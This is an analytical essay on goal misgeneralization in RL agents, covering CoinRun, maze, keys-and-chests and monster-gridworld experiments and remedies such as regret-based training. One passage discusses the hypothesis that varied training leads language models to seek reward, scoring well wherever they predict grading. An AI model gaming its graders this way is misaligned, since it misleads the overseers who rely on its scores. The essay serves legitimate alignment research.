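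The intended goal was documented before the test, since the game had always rewarded the agent for getting the coin. One could object that a platform game is about getting to the end and that the coin only marks the finish line. If so, the agent did what the game's designers wanted, and the reward code is wrong in the test levels. The training levels don't rule this out, because a designer with either goal would have written the same reward for them. However, Langosco and colleagues named the coin as the intended goal, and the coin is the only thing the code checks for. The objection is weaker here than in their later experiment with coloured objects in a maze.

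Finally, the test score was low compared with what was possible. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and those agents later collected coins anywhere in it. CoinRun therefore qualifies as an example of a wrong goal learned from correct rewards. It is an extreme example, because the rewards contained no information about which of the two goals was right.

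### Did the agent mistake the cause of its reward?

Some readers of the experiment describe it as causal confusion, which means mistaking something that always accompanies a cause for the cause itself. In CoinRun, moving right leads to the coin, and the coin leads to the reward. Another explanation leaves out the coin and has moving right lead directly to the reward. Both explanations predict the same observations in the training levels, but the second takes less to describe, so a network that favours simple solutions will tend to learn it.

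Unlike a program learning from a fixed set of pictures, an agent in a game can normally act and see what happens. A child who wonders whether the switch or the door turns on the light can try one without the other. The CoinRun agent could not run this kind of experiment in training, because the coin was always at the end of the level and no action would let it reach one without the other. The game's designers can separate the two by moving the coin in a few levels.

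This reading explains why placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels helped so much, while a thousandfold increase in the number of ordinary levels did not help at all. It also does not require the agent to plan or to store an explicit objective in its network. But the agent need not have a causal model of the game, even a wrong one. Training may simply have strengthened whatever behaviour went along with reward.

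*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates that simpler mechanism. Its toy experiment uses a policy small enough to write out as a table and a reward that depends on a hidden quality of each action. Actions can also have a trait that doesn't affect the reward but is correlated with the quality. The researchers keep the reward function the same in every run and change only how the trait is distributed among the actions. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. This matches the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's growth to its covariance with success. The trait could not spread if no action had it at the start.

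Moving right in CoinRun is an extreme example of such a trait. It covaried with reward in training as reliably as approaching the coin did, so training strengthened both. We can't tell from the covariance alone which one the trained agent will follow when they conflict. That depends on which is easier for the network to represent, and a constant preference for one direction is easier than finding a small object and steering towards it.

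### Cheese in a corner

Langosco and colleagues repeated the experiment in a maze, where the agent is a mouse and gets its reward from a piece of cheese. The cheese is normally in a random place. The researchers changed the training mazes so that it was always in the upper right corner, then tested the agent on ordinary mazes. The mouse ran to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

The reward is as sound as in CoinRun and is consistent with the same two goals. But the researchers added the regularity themselves, whereas in CoinRun it came with the game, so the maze is weaker evidence about whether such regularities enter training unnoticed. The maze is useful because of a follow-up experiment, in which the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged that region in steps. The agent did better on ordinary mazes as the region grew, but it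 kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner was already an imperfect guide in training.

In CoinRun, by contrast, a few randomly placed coins made a large difference. One plausible reason is that the mistake loses more reward there. A random coin may lie anywhere in the level, and an agent that misses it loses the whole reward. If the cheese is always somewhere near the corner, a mouse can head for the corner first and then look for the cheese, which takes only a few extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, a five-step detour reduces the reward by about half a percent, so the training signal against it is weak.

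*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows an agent learning this intermediate solution before the right one. In about a third of its training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability, then to go straight for the top left region, passing through the cheese where it could. It headed directly for the cheese only in the last phase. Each step brought the agent closer to the best possible reward and made its solution more complex by the paper's measure. Stopping training in the middle phase would have produced an agent that sought the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in most of the training episodes.

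### Yellow gems and red lines

In their other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that the agent could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the old shape and the old colour. Excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

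Nobody can say which choice was wrong, because the reward code covers only yellow lines and the test contained none. The researchers say this is goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. A designer who wanted yellow things would call it a success.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found another problem when they re-examined the original code. The game draws its picture at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and objects can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time.

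This could have biased the result towards the gem. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes for whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently, it will reach the gem first about 65 percent of the time. That is well below 89 percent, so invisibility probably explains only part of the result.

To study the preference, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends and with pure-coloured objects that always stay visible. This cut the time needed to train an agent on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents and ran them for over 10 million episodes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the red line was swapped for a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. These agents differed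 only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The network receives the picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line shows up in two of the grids, and an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red grid will see a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects and may prefer the one with the familiar shape. The apparent preference for colour over shape, or the reverse, therefore depends largely on which of the two grids the agent happened to learn to use.

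The researchers tested this by removing the background textures, which are not equally strong in all three colours, and offering a red line against a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and their choice accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how they chose between the red line and the yellow gem. The rest is unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape. The researchers expected no such arbitrary choice from 100 agents trained on a red line, because a red line on a black background is visible in only one colour grid. But these agents also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

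The experiment with coloured objects is therefore a poor example of a wrong goal, because it had no right goal. It illustrates underspecification very well, because the same reward code and procedure produced agents that pursued different goals, and their training scores would not have revealed the difference.

### An agent that asks which goal was meant

Armstrong and colleagues say they have solved the CoinRun problem with a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). The method is proprietary, but the paper describes the main steps. The agent first trains on ordinary levels. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, moving mostly right and storing the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these with the training images and proposes two reward functions that both fit the training rewards but differ on the new images.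 One rewards reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewards getting the coin.

The agent can then be cautious and aim for the average of the two, or it can show a person two images and ask which one deserves the reward. After the person answers, it trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
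|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, aiming for both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The improvement is substantial and reflects a real change in behaviour. In the level where the standard agent got stuck against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. But it still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also seen examples of the new situation before the test, trained further on levels of that kind, and learned from a person which goal was right.

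That last piece of help fits the diagnosis of the original failure. The training rewards were equally compatible with two goals, and the person supplied the one bit of information needed to choose between them. The cautious agent did without that bit, but only because an agent in CoinRun can pursue both goals by taking the coin on its way right. An agent cannot satisfy both goals when reaching one object ends the episode, as in the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

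### More varied training

If the rewards are consistent with two goals, the obvious remedy is to add training situations in which the goals conflict. This worked both times in CoinRun, once with random coins in 2 percent of the levels and once with coins spread over the last fifth of every level. But it may also make agents play worse. A reader of the first write-up noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with random coins grew. He guessed that they had learned that going right was not enough before they had become good at anything more complicated.

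The variety has to be of the right kind. The 100,000 ordinary levels were already diverse, which is why the agent learned to handle enemies and obstacles it had never met. They were identical in the one respect that mattered. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with the remedy, since designers have to anticipate which fixed features of training will change later. Adding random coins is easy for someone who already suspects that the agent is ignoring the coin. (Methods based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got, try to find such levels automatically.)

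Recent work on language models raises a different concern, that training on varied tasks may favour the goal of seeking reward. A model that works out what its grader rewards can use the same approach in every task, whereas a trick specific to one task doesn't help with the others.

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, explores this idea with a toy model. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't, and follows how each kind spreads and improves. If reasoning about reward gives better results at the start and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, then adding enough different tasks makes it dominate, even if it was very rare at first. The essay acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve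 the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. It presents the conclusion as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by training small language models on more and more environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

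The CoinRun agent could not have learned to seek reward in this sense, because its images contain nothing about the program that computes its reward. Going for the coin is the strategy that works for it in every varied level. A language model, however, can learn a good deal about how people train and grade it. Varied training might stop such a model from doing the equivalent of running right, but leave it pursuing high grades instead. The kind of test that exposed the CoinRun agent would be less likely to catch this, because a model that seeks reward will score well wherever it predicts that someone will grade it.

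## The keys-and-chests maze

In CoinRun, going right matched the reward perfectly throughout training. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which the match is looser and the agent might learn to pursue something that is only a means to its reward. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests, and earns reward only for opening chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up one key.

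Barnett wanted training to have few keys and many chests. An agent that collected every key would then do very well, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. In the test there would be many keys and few chests, and Barnett expected the agent to spend all its time collecting keys and earn nothing. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce for our ancestors and people still crave now that they are plentiful. He also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. If the agent behaved more like the first, it had learned the wrong goal.

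Two years later, Koch, Langosco and colleagues built the game for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They adapted it from Heist, a game in the same collection as CoinRun. In Heist, the player needs keys to get through locks and steal a gem. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

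The result was milder than Barnett's prediction. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The researchers described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent learned this goal partly because keys turn up more often than rewards.

### What the extra keys cost

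The reward code has no obvious fault. In both training and the test, it rewards the agent for each chest it opens and for nothing else. It is less clear that the agent's behaviour was bad by this measure. Langosco and colleagues point out that collecting all the keys first doesn't increase the episode reward and lowers the discounted total. Both statements are true, but if the agent opens every chest before the episode ends, its undiscounted reward is the same as if it had gone to the chests directly.

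Discounting does reduce the value of delayed rewards, but with a discount factor of 0.999 the reduction is small. A 20-step detour still leaves a chest worth 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent, of its value without the detour.

Suppose a maze has three chests worth 1 each, and an efficient agent opens them at steps 20, 40 and 60. Its discounted reward is 2.89. An agent that first collects every key in the maze might open them at steps 100, 110 and 120, for a reward of 2.69, which is 7 percent less. An agent that opens two chests at steps 20 and 40 but never gets to the third earns 1.94, a third less than the efficient agent.

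Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward in the test but sets no threshold. Losing a third of the reward plausibly qualifies, but it is hard to call the reward low after a 7 percent loss, particularly since the designers wanted the agent to open chests and never said that it should hurry. The experiment shows a wrong goal only if the agent failed to open chests that it could have opened.

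The same arithmetic helps explain why training did not remove the habit. The rewards were right, but they gave the agent very little reason to stop collecting keys it did not need. An agent that walks past a chest to get another key loses a little reward in training too, so the training mazes, unlike the CoinRun levels, did contain distinguishing situations. But the loss was a percent or two at a time. Sometimes there was no loss, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a short detour to pick up several keys can be the best plan if it speeds up the later chests.

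### Keys that the agent could not pick up

In some test runs the agent certainly lost reward. The top right corner of the picture shows the keys that the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these keys too, while chests remained unopened.

This is some evidence that the sight of a key attracted the agent even when it had more than enough. But the agent also misread the picture. It already had those keys, so chasing them didn't serve even a goal of collecting keys. A full inventory must also have been rare in training, because there was almost always a chest nearby to spend a key on. Part of the failure is therefore capability misgeneralization, a loss of skill in an unfamiliar situation, and the way the game displays its inventory contributed to it.

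So the loss of reward is most obvious in the runs where the agent was least competent. When it collected real keys efficiently and then opened the chests, it lost almost no reward. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds, but not how often the agent got stuck on the inventory or how many chests it left closed.

The paper reports that throughout training, the agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This gap would show that the agent fell short in the test mazes if a perfect agent could earn the same reward in both, but that depends on the number of keys and chests. Each chest takes one key to open, so the most chests an agent can open is the smaller of the two numbers. If the training mazes had 4 keys and 8 chests and the test mazes had 8 keys and 4 chests, the limit would be 4 in both. If the test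 mazes instead had 4 keys and 2 chests, the limit there would be 2, and even a perfect agent would earn half as much as in the training mazes. Both examples fit the ratios in the paper.

Langosco and colleagues do not give the actual numbers in the paper, nor do they give the reward per chest, the time limit or the rule for ending an episode. Readers have to get these from the released code. This analysis relies on the published descriptions, not the code. The gap in average reward could come from slow agents, agents stuck on the inventory, agents that ran out of time, or a lower limit on the score.

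### Collecting every key and then opening every chest

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, presented the experiments in an online post, where a commenter proposed a different description of the agent: "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". The commenter asked whether the agent did go on to open all the chests when it wasn't stuck on its inventory.

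If the agent still opened the chests, it achieved the intended goal inefficiently, by collecting more keys than it needed. Someone who buys ten stamps to post three letters has wasted some money, but we wouldn't conclude that they care about stamps and not about letters. Collecting every key is also a sensible rule to learn from the training mazes, where every key could open a chest and collecting them all would have wasted nothing.

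The order of the agent's actions is some evidence against this reading, but how much depends on the missing rule for ending an episode. If opening the last chest ends the episode, an agent that values keys has a good reason to leave that chest until it has collected all the keys. If the episode continues, the agent can open the chests first and collect the spare keys afterwards, so leaving the chests until last looks more like a habit carried over from training. A count of unopened chests in the runs without the inventory problem would help decide between the two descriptions. So would Barnett's comparison with hand-written programs, which the researchers did not report.

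The original experiment therefore falls short of an existence proof, because it lacks evidence that a competent agent scored badly. The reward was correct, and the prediction was unusually well documented, since Barnett named both the intended goal and the proxy goal before anyone had trained an agent. Rohin Shah, summarizing the project at the time, singled out CoinRun as a particularly clear case, and the comparison supports his judgment.

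### The game rebuilt

Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a new version of the game for their study of goal misgeneralization, and it removes several of these faults.

| | Original game | Rebuilt game |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests in ordinary training mazes | Twice as many chests as keys | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Keys and chests in test mazes | Twice as many keys as chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Most chests an agent can open | Not reported | 3 in both |
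| Keys the agent is carrying | Drawn in the corner of the picture | In a separate layer of the input |
| End of the episode | Not reported | After the last chest that can be opened, or after 128 steps |
| Best possible score | Not reported | Computed for each maze |

The agent is a mouse in a grid of 13 by 13 squares, about a quarter of which are walls. It receives five separate layers of input, showing the walls, its position, the remaining chests, the remaining keys and its inventory, so that a key in the inventory no longer looks like one on the floor. Walls can cut off some keys or chests, so the limit of three is not always reachable.

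The researchers also write down both goals as reward functions. They train only on the true goal, which gives +1 for each chest. The proxy goal gives 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose η is 0.1 and there is no discounting. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent maximises the proxy goal by collecting 3 keys and opening 3 chests, which scores 2.7 + 0.3 = 3. This also earns the maximum of 3 under the true goal. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the episode ends when the agent opens the third chest. An agent that goes directly for the chests again scores 3 under both goals, but if it collects all 10 keys before opening the third chest, it scores 9.3 under the proxy goal. The two goals therefore call for different behaviour in this maze.

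To compute the best possible score, the researchers try every order in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ways to choose and order three of the chests, and 5 ways to interleave the two so that the mouse always has a key when it needs one. That makes 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences. Swapping the numbers of keys and chests gives the same total. If the mouse opens the chests at steps s₁, s₂ and s₃, its score is

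γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + γ^(s₃−1),

and the best sequence gives the highest score possible in that maze. The original experiment had no such benchmark.

The discount factor is again 0.999, so speed matters little. Even a chest opened on the last of the 128 steps keeps 88 percent of its value. An agent that falls more than 12 percent short of the best possible score must therefore have left chests unopened. The time limit makes this a real risk for an agent that always collects ten keys first.

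Agents trained on ordinary mazes with a small share of test mazes mixed in did well on ordinary mazes and badly on test mazes. To find out whether these agents were pursuing keys, the researchers recorded how many keys the mouse carried on average. A test maze has at most three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has collected some it can't use. The agents that earned little reward also carried many keys on average.

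The mouse learned to collect too many keys even though it could see the whole maze. A reader of Barnett's proposal had doubted in 2019 that this would happen, thinking that an agent that could see the whole maze would easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would work just as well in the test.

The evidence isn't perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy goal is difficult to define in this game, and the average inventory doesn't distinguish an agent that wants keys from one that collects them all before turning to the chests. They also sort mazes only by the number of keys and chests, although in some layouts all the spare keys might lie on the best route. In one of their control runs, agents trained only on mazes with many keys did worse on mazes with few keys and many chests. A preference for keys wouldn't explain that result, so some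 of the loss in the opposite direction may also come from unfamiliar mazes rather than a wrong goal.

Still, the rebuilt game is a much better example than the original. It has a correct reward, a known best score, an inventory that the agent can't mistake for loose keys, and a direct measure of excessive collecting. It also goes beyond CoinRun in one respect, because some agents learned the wrong goal even though their rewards contained information about which goal was right. That information came from the small share of their training mazes that had more keys than chests.

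### Choosing mazes by regret

The purpose of the rebuilt game was to test a way of finding distinguishing situations that designers have not thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for mazes with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here θ is a maze, π is the agent's policy, and V is the expected discounted reward. An agent that collects useless keys has low regret in ordinary mazes and high regret in mazes with few chests. Concentrating training on high-regret mazes will therefore select the ones that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal, even if no one has named the proxy.

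The researchers prove that this works in the ideal case. An agent that sees the whole maze could in principle play every maze perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε, that policy's reward is within ε of the best possible in any maze, and therefore also on average over any mixture of test mazes. Training for the best average reward carries no such guarantee, and the guarantee for regret training covers only mazes that the training method can generate.

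The method looks for high regret rather than low reward, and the difference matters. In a related game with a mouse and a piece of cheese, the researchers selected the mazes where the agent scored worst. Usually about 80 percent of those mazes were impossible to solve, so the agent earned nothing in them and learned nothing. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no agent could do better.

In practice, the training program keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. It repeatedly samples new mazes from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. This method is called prioritized level replay. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored mazes, such as moving a wall or a key, and keeps the altered mazes where the agent's regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could produce more distinguishing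 mazes from existing distinguishing mazes, but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

The team compared these methods with ordinary random sampling in three games. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in the mixture from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and also tested shares of 0% and 100%.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed with random sampling | ACCEL with exact regret |
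|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% | Robust at every share tested above zero |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Robust at every share tested above zero |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% | Robust at every share tested above zero |

The dish game is somewhat artificial, since the researchers showed the agent the dish in six identical input layers to make it a more tempting goal. Even so, random sampling needed fewer distinguishing mazes there than in the other two games. Longer training helped a little. With one distinguishing maze in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. When such mazes were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

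The last column of the table depends on knowing the best possible score in each maze, which the researchers could compute because the mazes are small. That isn't possible for most real tasks, so they also tried a practical estimate, the agent's highest score so far in a maze minus its current average.

This estimate worked reasonably well in the two cheese games but failed with keys and chests, where ACCEL using it did worse than random sampling. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, for example, an agent might always collect keys and open just one chest before time runs out, scoring about 0.9. If the best possible score is 2.9, the true regret is 2. But because the agent has never scored above 0.9 there, its estimated regret is close to zero and the training program discards the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent is unlikely to stumble on a high score in such mazes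 because chests are rare.

A separate version of ACCEL could change the numbers of keys and chests freely. It filled its store with distinguishing mazes under either measure of regret, even when the original mixture contained none. However, the designers had already specified the balance between keys and chests as something this version could vary.

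## The monster-and-shield gridworld and the length of an episode

Each example so far changed the layout for the test, by moving a coin or adding keys. In the monster gridworld of Shah and colleagues, the test uses the same game and starting objects but runs for longer.

The game takes place on a 14-by-14 grid that initially contains the agent, 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision carries no penalty and destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no reward, and the agent can hold at most 10. The monsters chase the agent, and each turn they have a 20 percent chance of moving twice, so the agent can't outrun them for long. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it is holding.

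The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length. Training lasted at least 3 billion steps, by which time the scores had stopped improving. For each length, they discarded the best and worst seeds, then ran the other eight agents on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

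Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but afterward trained agents have often destroyed them all. From then on, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps collected shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they picked up only the shields that happened to be in their way. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples, though they did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum that runs from preferring shields only when monsters are present, which is the intended goal, to preferring them always.

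### Eight agents out of ten

An average in the middle of the spectrum can arise in two ways. Each agent may have a moderate preference for shields, or some agents may always prefer shields while others have learned the intended goal. The published curves average over the eight agents and would look much the same in both cases. On their page of videos, Shah and colleagues describe a 25-step agent that doesn't switch completely to apples even when all the monsters are gone. This favours the first possibility, but a description of selected videos is not a count. (They also posted randomly selected ones.)

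Dropping the best and worst seeds keeps one unusual agent from distorting the average. The researchers dropped both at all three training lengths, so this is unlikely to have produced the difference between the lengths. But it removes the agents that would reveal most about how much the outcome varies. If one of the ten 25-step agents had learned the intended goal, it would probably have scored best, and the researchers would have discarded it.

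Ten seeds are also too few to reveal rare outcomes. In their simplified maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that about one in 500 training runs produced an agent that solved the task in an unusual way. At that rate, ten runs would have only a 2 percent chance of including such an agent. These limits don't undermine an existence proof, which needs only one example.

### What 25 steps leave open

An example with invented figures shows why training on short episodes can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. Suppose the monsters always last exactly 25 steps, and the agent then needs 8 steps to reach each apple. One agent always prefers shields, and another prefers them only while there are monsters, then switches to apples. In a 25-step episode, the two behave identically and get the same score. In a 200-step episode, the second agent has 175 steps left for apples and collects about 22,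 while the first collects none.

In the real game the two goals did not tie exactly, because the monsters sometimes disappeared early. Suppose this happened soon enough for the agent to reach one extra apple in one of every 50 training episodes. An agent that always preferred shields would then lose an average of 0.02 points per episode in training and about 22 points in the test. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that training can stop at a policy whose loss in training is this small.

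One could object that the designers gave the agent the wrong objective. Training on 25-step episodes maximizes only the expected discounted total of the first 25 rewards, so the episode length is as much a part of the objective as the reward function. A designer who wants good behaviour for 200 steps but trains on 25 is maximizing something other than what they want. Wentworth's argument in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* supports this objection, since he counts the training situations as part of the objective.

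Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the short episodes affected the agent's incentives. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two uses of a cut-off. In some tasks the time limit is part of the task, and only what happens before it matters. In others the task has no natural end, and designers cut training into short episodes to give the agent more varied experience. Treating the second kind of task like the first can teach the wrong behaviour. When Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of 300 steps, with the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This "photo finish" gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the episode had continued.

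If the designer wants the robot to keep hopping, the 300-step objective is wrong, because it rewards the fall. The monster gridworld has no such conflict, since nothing about a 25-step episode makes a useless shield worth having. If anything, short episodes make shields less valuable, because a shield picked up at step 24 will probably never be needed, and destroying a monster brings less benefit when little time is left. The agent learned to collect useless shields because it had hardly ever been in a situation where doing so lowered its score, not because the habit raised its score in training.

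The designers could have created that situation without lengthening the episodes by starting some of them with no monsters. With an apple every 8 steps, an agent that always preferred shields would then get nothing in 25 steps, while one with the intended goal would get three apples. The same reward code and cut-off would therefore have penalized the wrong goal. This is the best reason to count the example as a wrong goal learned from correct rewards, though designers who knew their agent would run for 200 steps still had good reason to train it on what happens after step 25.

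Pardo and colleagues propose another remedy for tasks without a natural end. At the cut-off, the training program adds the network's own estimate of the reward still to come, instead of treating it as zero. A hopping robot trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps kept going for at least a million steps. Shah and colleagues do not say how they handled the cut-off. The method would probably not have been enough in their game, because it depends on reliable estimates, and an agent that has rarely seen a grid without monsters has little basis for estimating what it could earn there. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting positions for this problem.

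### Apples earned reward and shields did not

Shah and colleagues point out that training included the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agent received rewards for the apples it ate and none for picking up shields.

This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the reward code was faulty. Unlike in CoinRun, where rewarding either goal would have produced identical rewards in training, rewarding shields in the monster gridworld would have changed the rewards from the first shield onwards. A learner that compared possible reward functions with its experience could therefore have ruled out a reward for shields.

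But the agent's training algorithm doesn't compare reward functions. Shah and colleagues used V-MPO, which Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, describe. The algorithm calculates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things turned out than the network had estimated for that state. It keeps the half of the actions with the highest advantages and strengthens each in proportion to

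exp(A / η),

where A is the advantage and η is a number that training adjusts.

Suppose that a monster is about to catch an unprotected agent, so the network predicts the loss of a point. The agent grabs a shield and loses nothing, so the action has an advantage of +1. Now suppose that the agent is in a safe corner, where the network predicts no reward, and it finds an apple. The advantage is again +1, so training strengthens both actions equally, even though the reward code gives nothing for a shield. To learn that shields are sometimes useless, an agent has to visit states in which they are useless, and the 25-step agents saw few of those. The reply shows that the rewards were correct, but it overstates how much this kind of learner could learn from them.

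The agent might also have had the right goal but a mistaken expectation. In 25 steps it had little opportunity to learn that destroyed monsters stay away, so an agent that cared only about eating apples and avoiding collisions might sensibly keep a few spare shields in case more monsters appeared. The limit of ten shields offers a way to test this. Five shields are enough for another full set of five monsters, and an agent that already holds ten has no use for an eleventh. If the 25-step agents kept chasing shields while holding ten, caution would not explain their behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require this test, but it would matter to anyone who takes the example as evidence about the agent's goal.

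### Making the monsters faster

Rohin Shah later described from memory how the team arrived at the final game, adding that some details were probably wrong. From the beginning, the team wanted shields to be so important in short episodes that the agent would keep collecting them in long ones. Getting a clean result took a lot of adjustment.

In one early version, the agent ran around the grid to avoid the monsters and didn't bother with shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version, the agent seemed to move somewhat randomly instead of planning a route. Shah thought the apples and shields might have been so close together that planning brought little benefit. If so, the team probably used fewer objects or a larger grid.

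These changes affected which behaviour worked well in training, but not what the agent was rewarded for. Faster monsters made shields necessary, and otherwise the agent would have had no reason to learn the proxy goal. Repeated attempts would be more worrying if the published result could be luck. If a researcher tests 20 ineffective drugs, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to work, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. But Shah and colleagues compared groups of eight agents, each tested on 100 episodes, and the behaviour matched what they had predicted before they started. The final game can therefore serve as an existence proof, however many versions came before it.

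The adjustments do make the game useless for estimating how often agents learn wrong goals. When a team changes a game until the effect appears, the result is little evidence about games that weren't adjusted this way, and there is no record of how many versions failed. One reader of Shah's account concluded that competent pursuit of a wrong goal occurs in unusual circumstances and isn't the default in most situations. Shah agreed about the systems of the time, but not about future systems with more general abilities. In their blog post, Shah and colleagues asked for follow-up work on how likely the effect is in practice. In their paper, they suggest measuring this by varying, in the test, features that stay fixed during training and counting how many of them lead to a wrong goal.

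The maze experiments of Brown and Young come closer to such a count. They trained 298 agents on 190 combinations of goals and distracting objects, then tested them on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. This systematic coverage let them report general tendencies, such as that agents usually followed an object's shape more than its colour. But in most pairs neither object was the right one to choose, so the results show how preferences carry over to new situations but don't measure how often those preferences turn out wrong.

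### When cutting down the last tree pays

The team originally wanted a version of the monster game without episodes, in which the agent would never stop learning. According to Shah, they couldn't find an algorithm that worked, and the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. They eventually removed the shields and ended up with the tree-chopping gridworld. It is a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees, and the agent gets a reward of +1 for each tree it chops down.

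This game has no episode length to get wrong, but the agent's situation still changes over time. As the agent gets better at chopping trees, it creates a grid with few of them, which it has never seen before.

If n trees are standing and n is below 10, the chance that a new one appears at a given step is

r(n) = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)).

With no trees left, the logarithm is zero and the chance falls to one in a million. The last column of the table gives the discount factor above which an agent does better by leaving the last of the n trees standing.

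| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree | Leaving the last of them pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps | 0.920 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps | 0.978 |
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps | 0.987 |

The figures in the last column come from a simplified calculation that ignores walking. Chopping the last tree earns 1 immediately. An agent that leaves it standing, and chops only the new trees that appear beside it, earns an average of 0.087 at every later step. With discounting, these later rewards are worth

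0.087 × γ / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, the later rewards are worth 0.78, so the agent should chop the last tree even though it will then have nothing to chop for about a million steps. If γ is 0.99, they are worth 8.6, and the agent should leave the tree alone. The same reasoning applies to larger numbers of trees, except that chopping one then reduces the chance of a new tree instead of eliminating it. If the agent has to walk seven steps to each new tree, waiting is worth less, and the value of γ above which it should leave the last tree alone rises from 0.92 to about 0.96.

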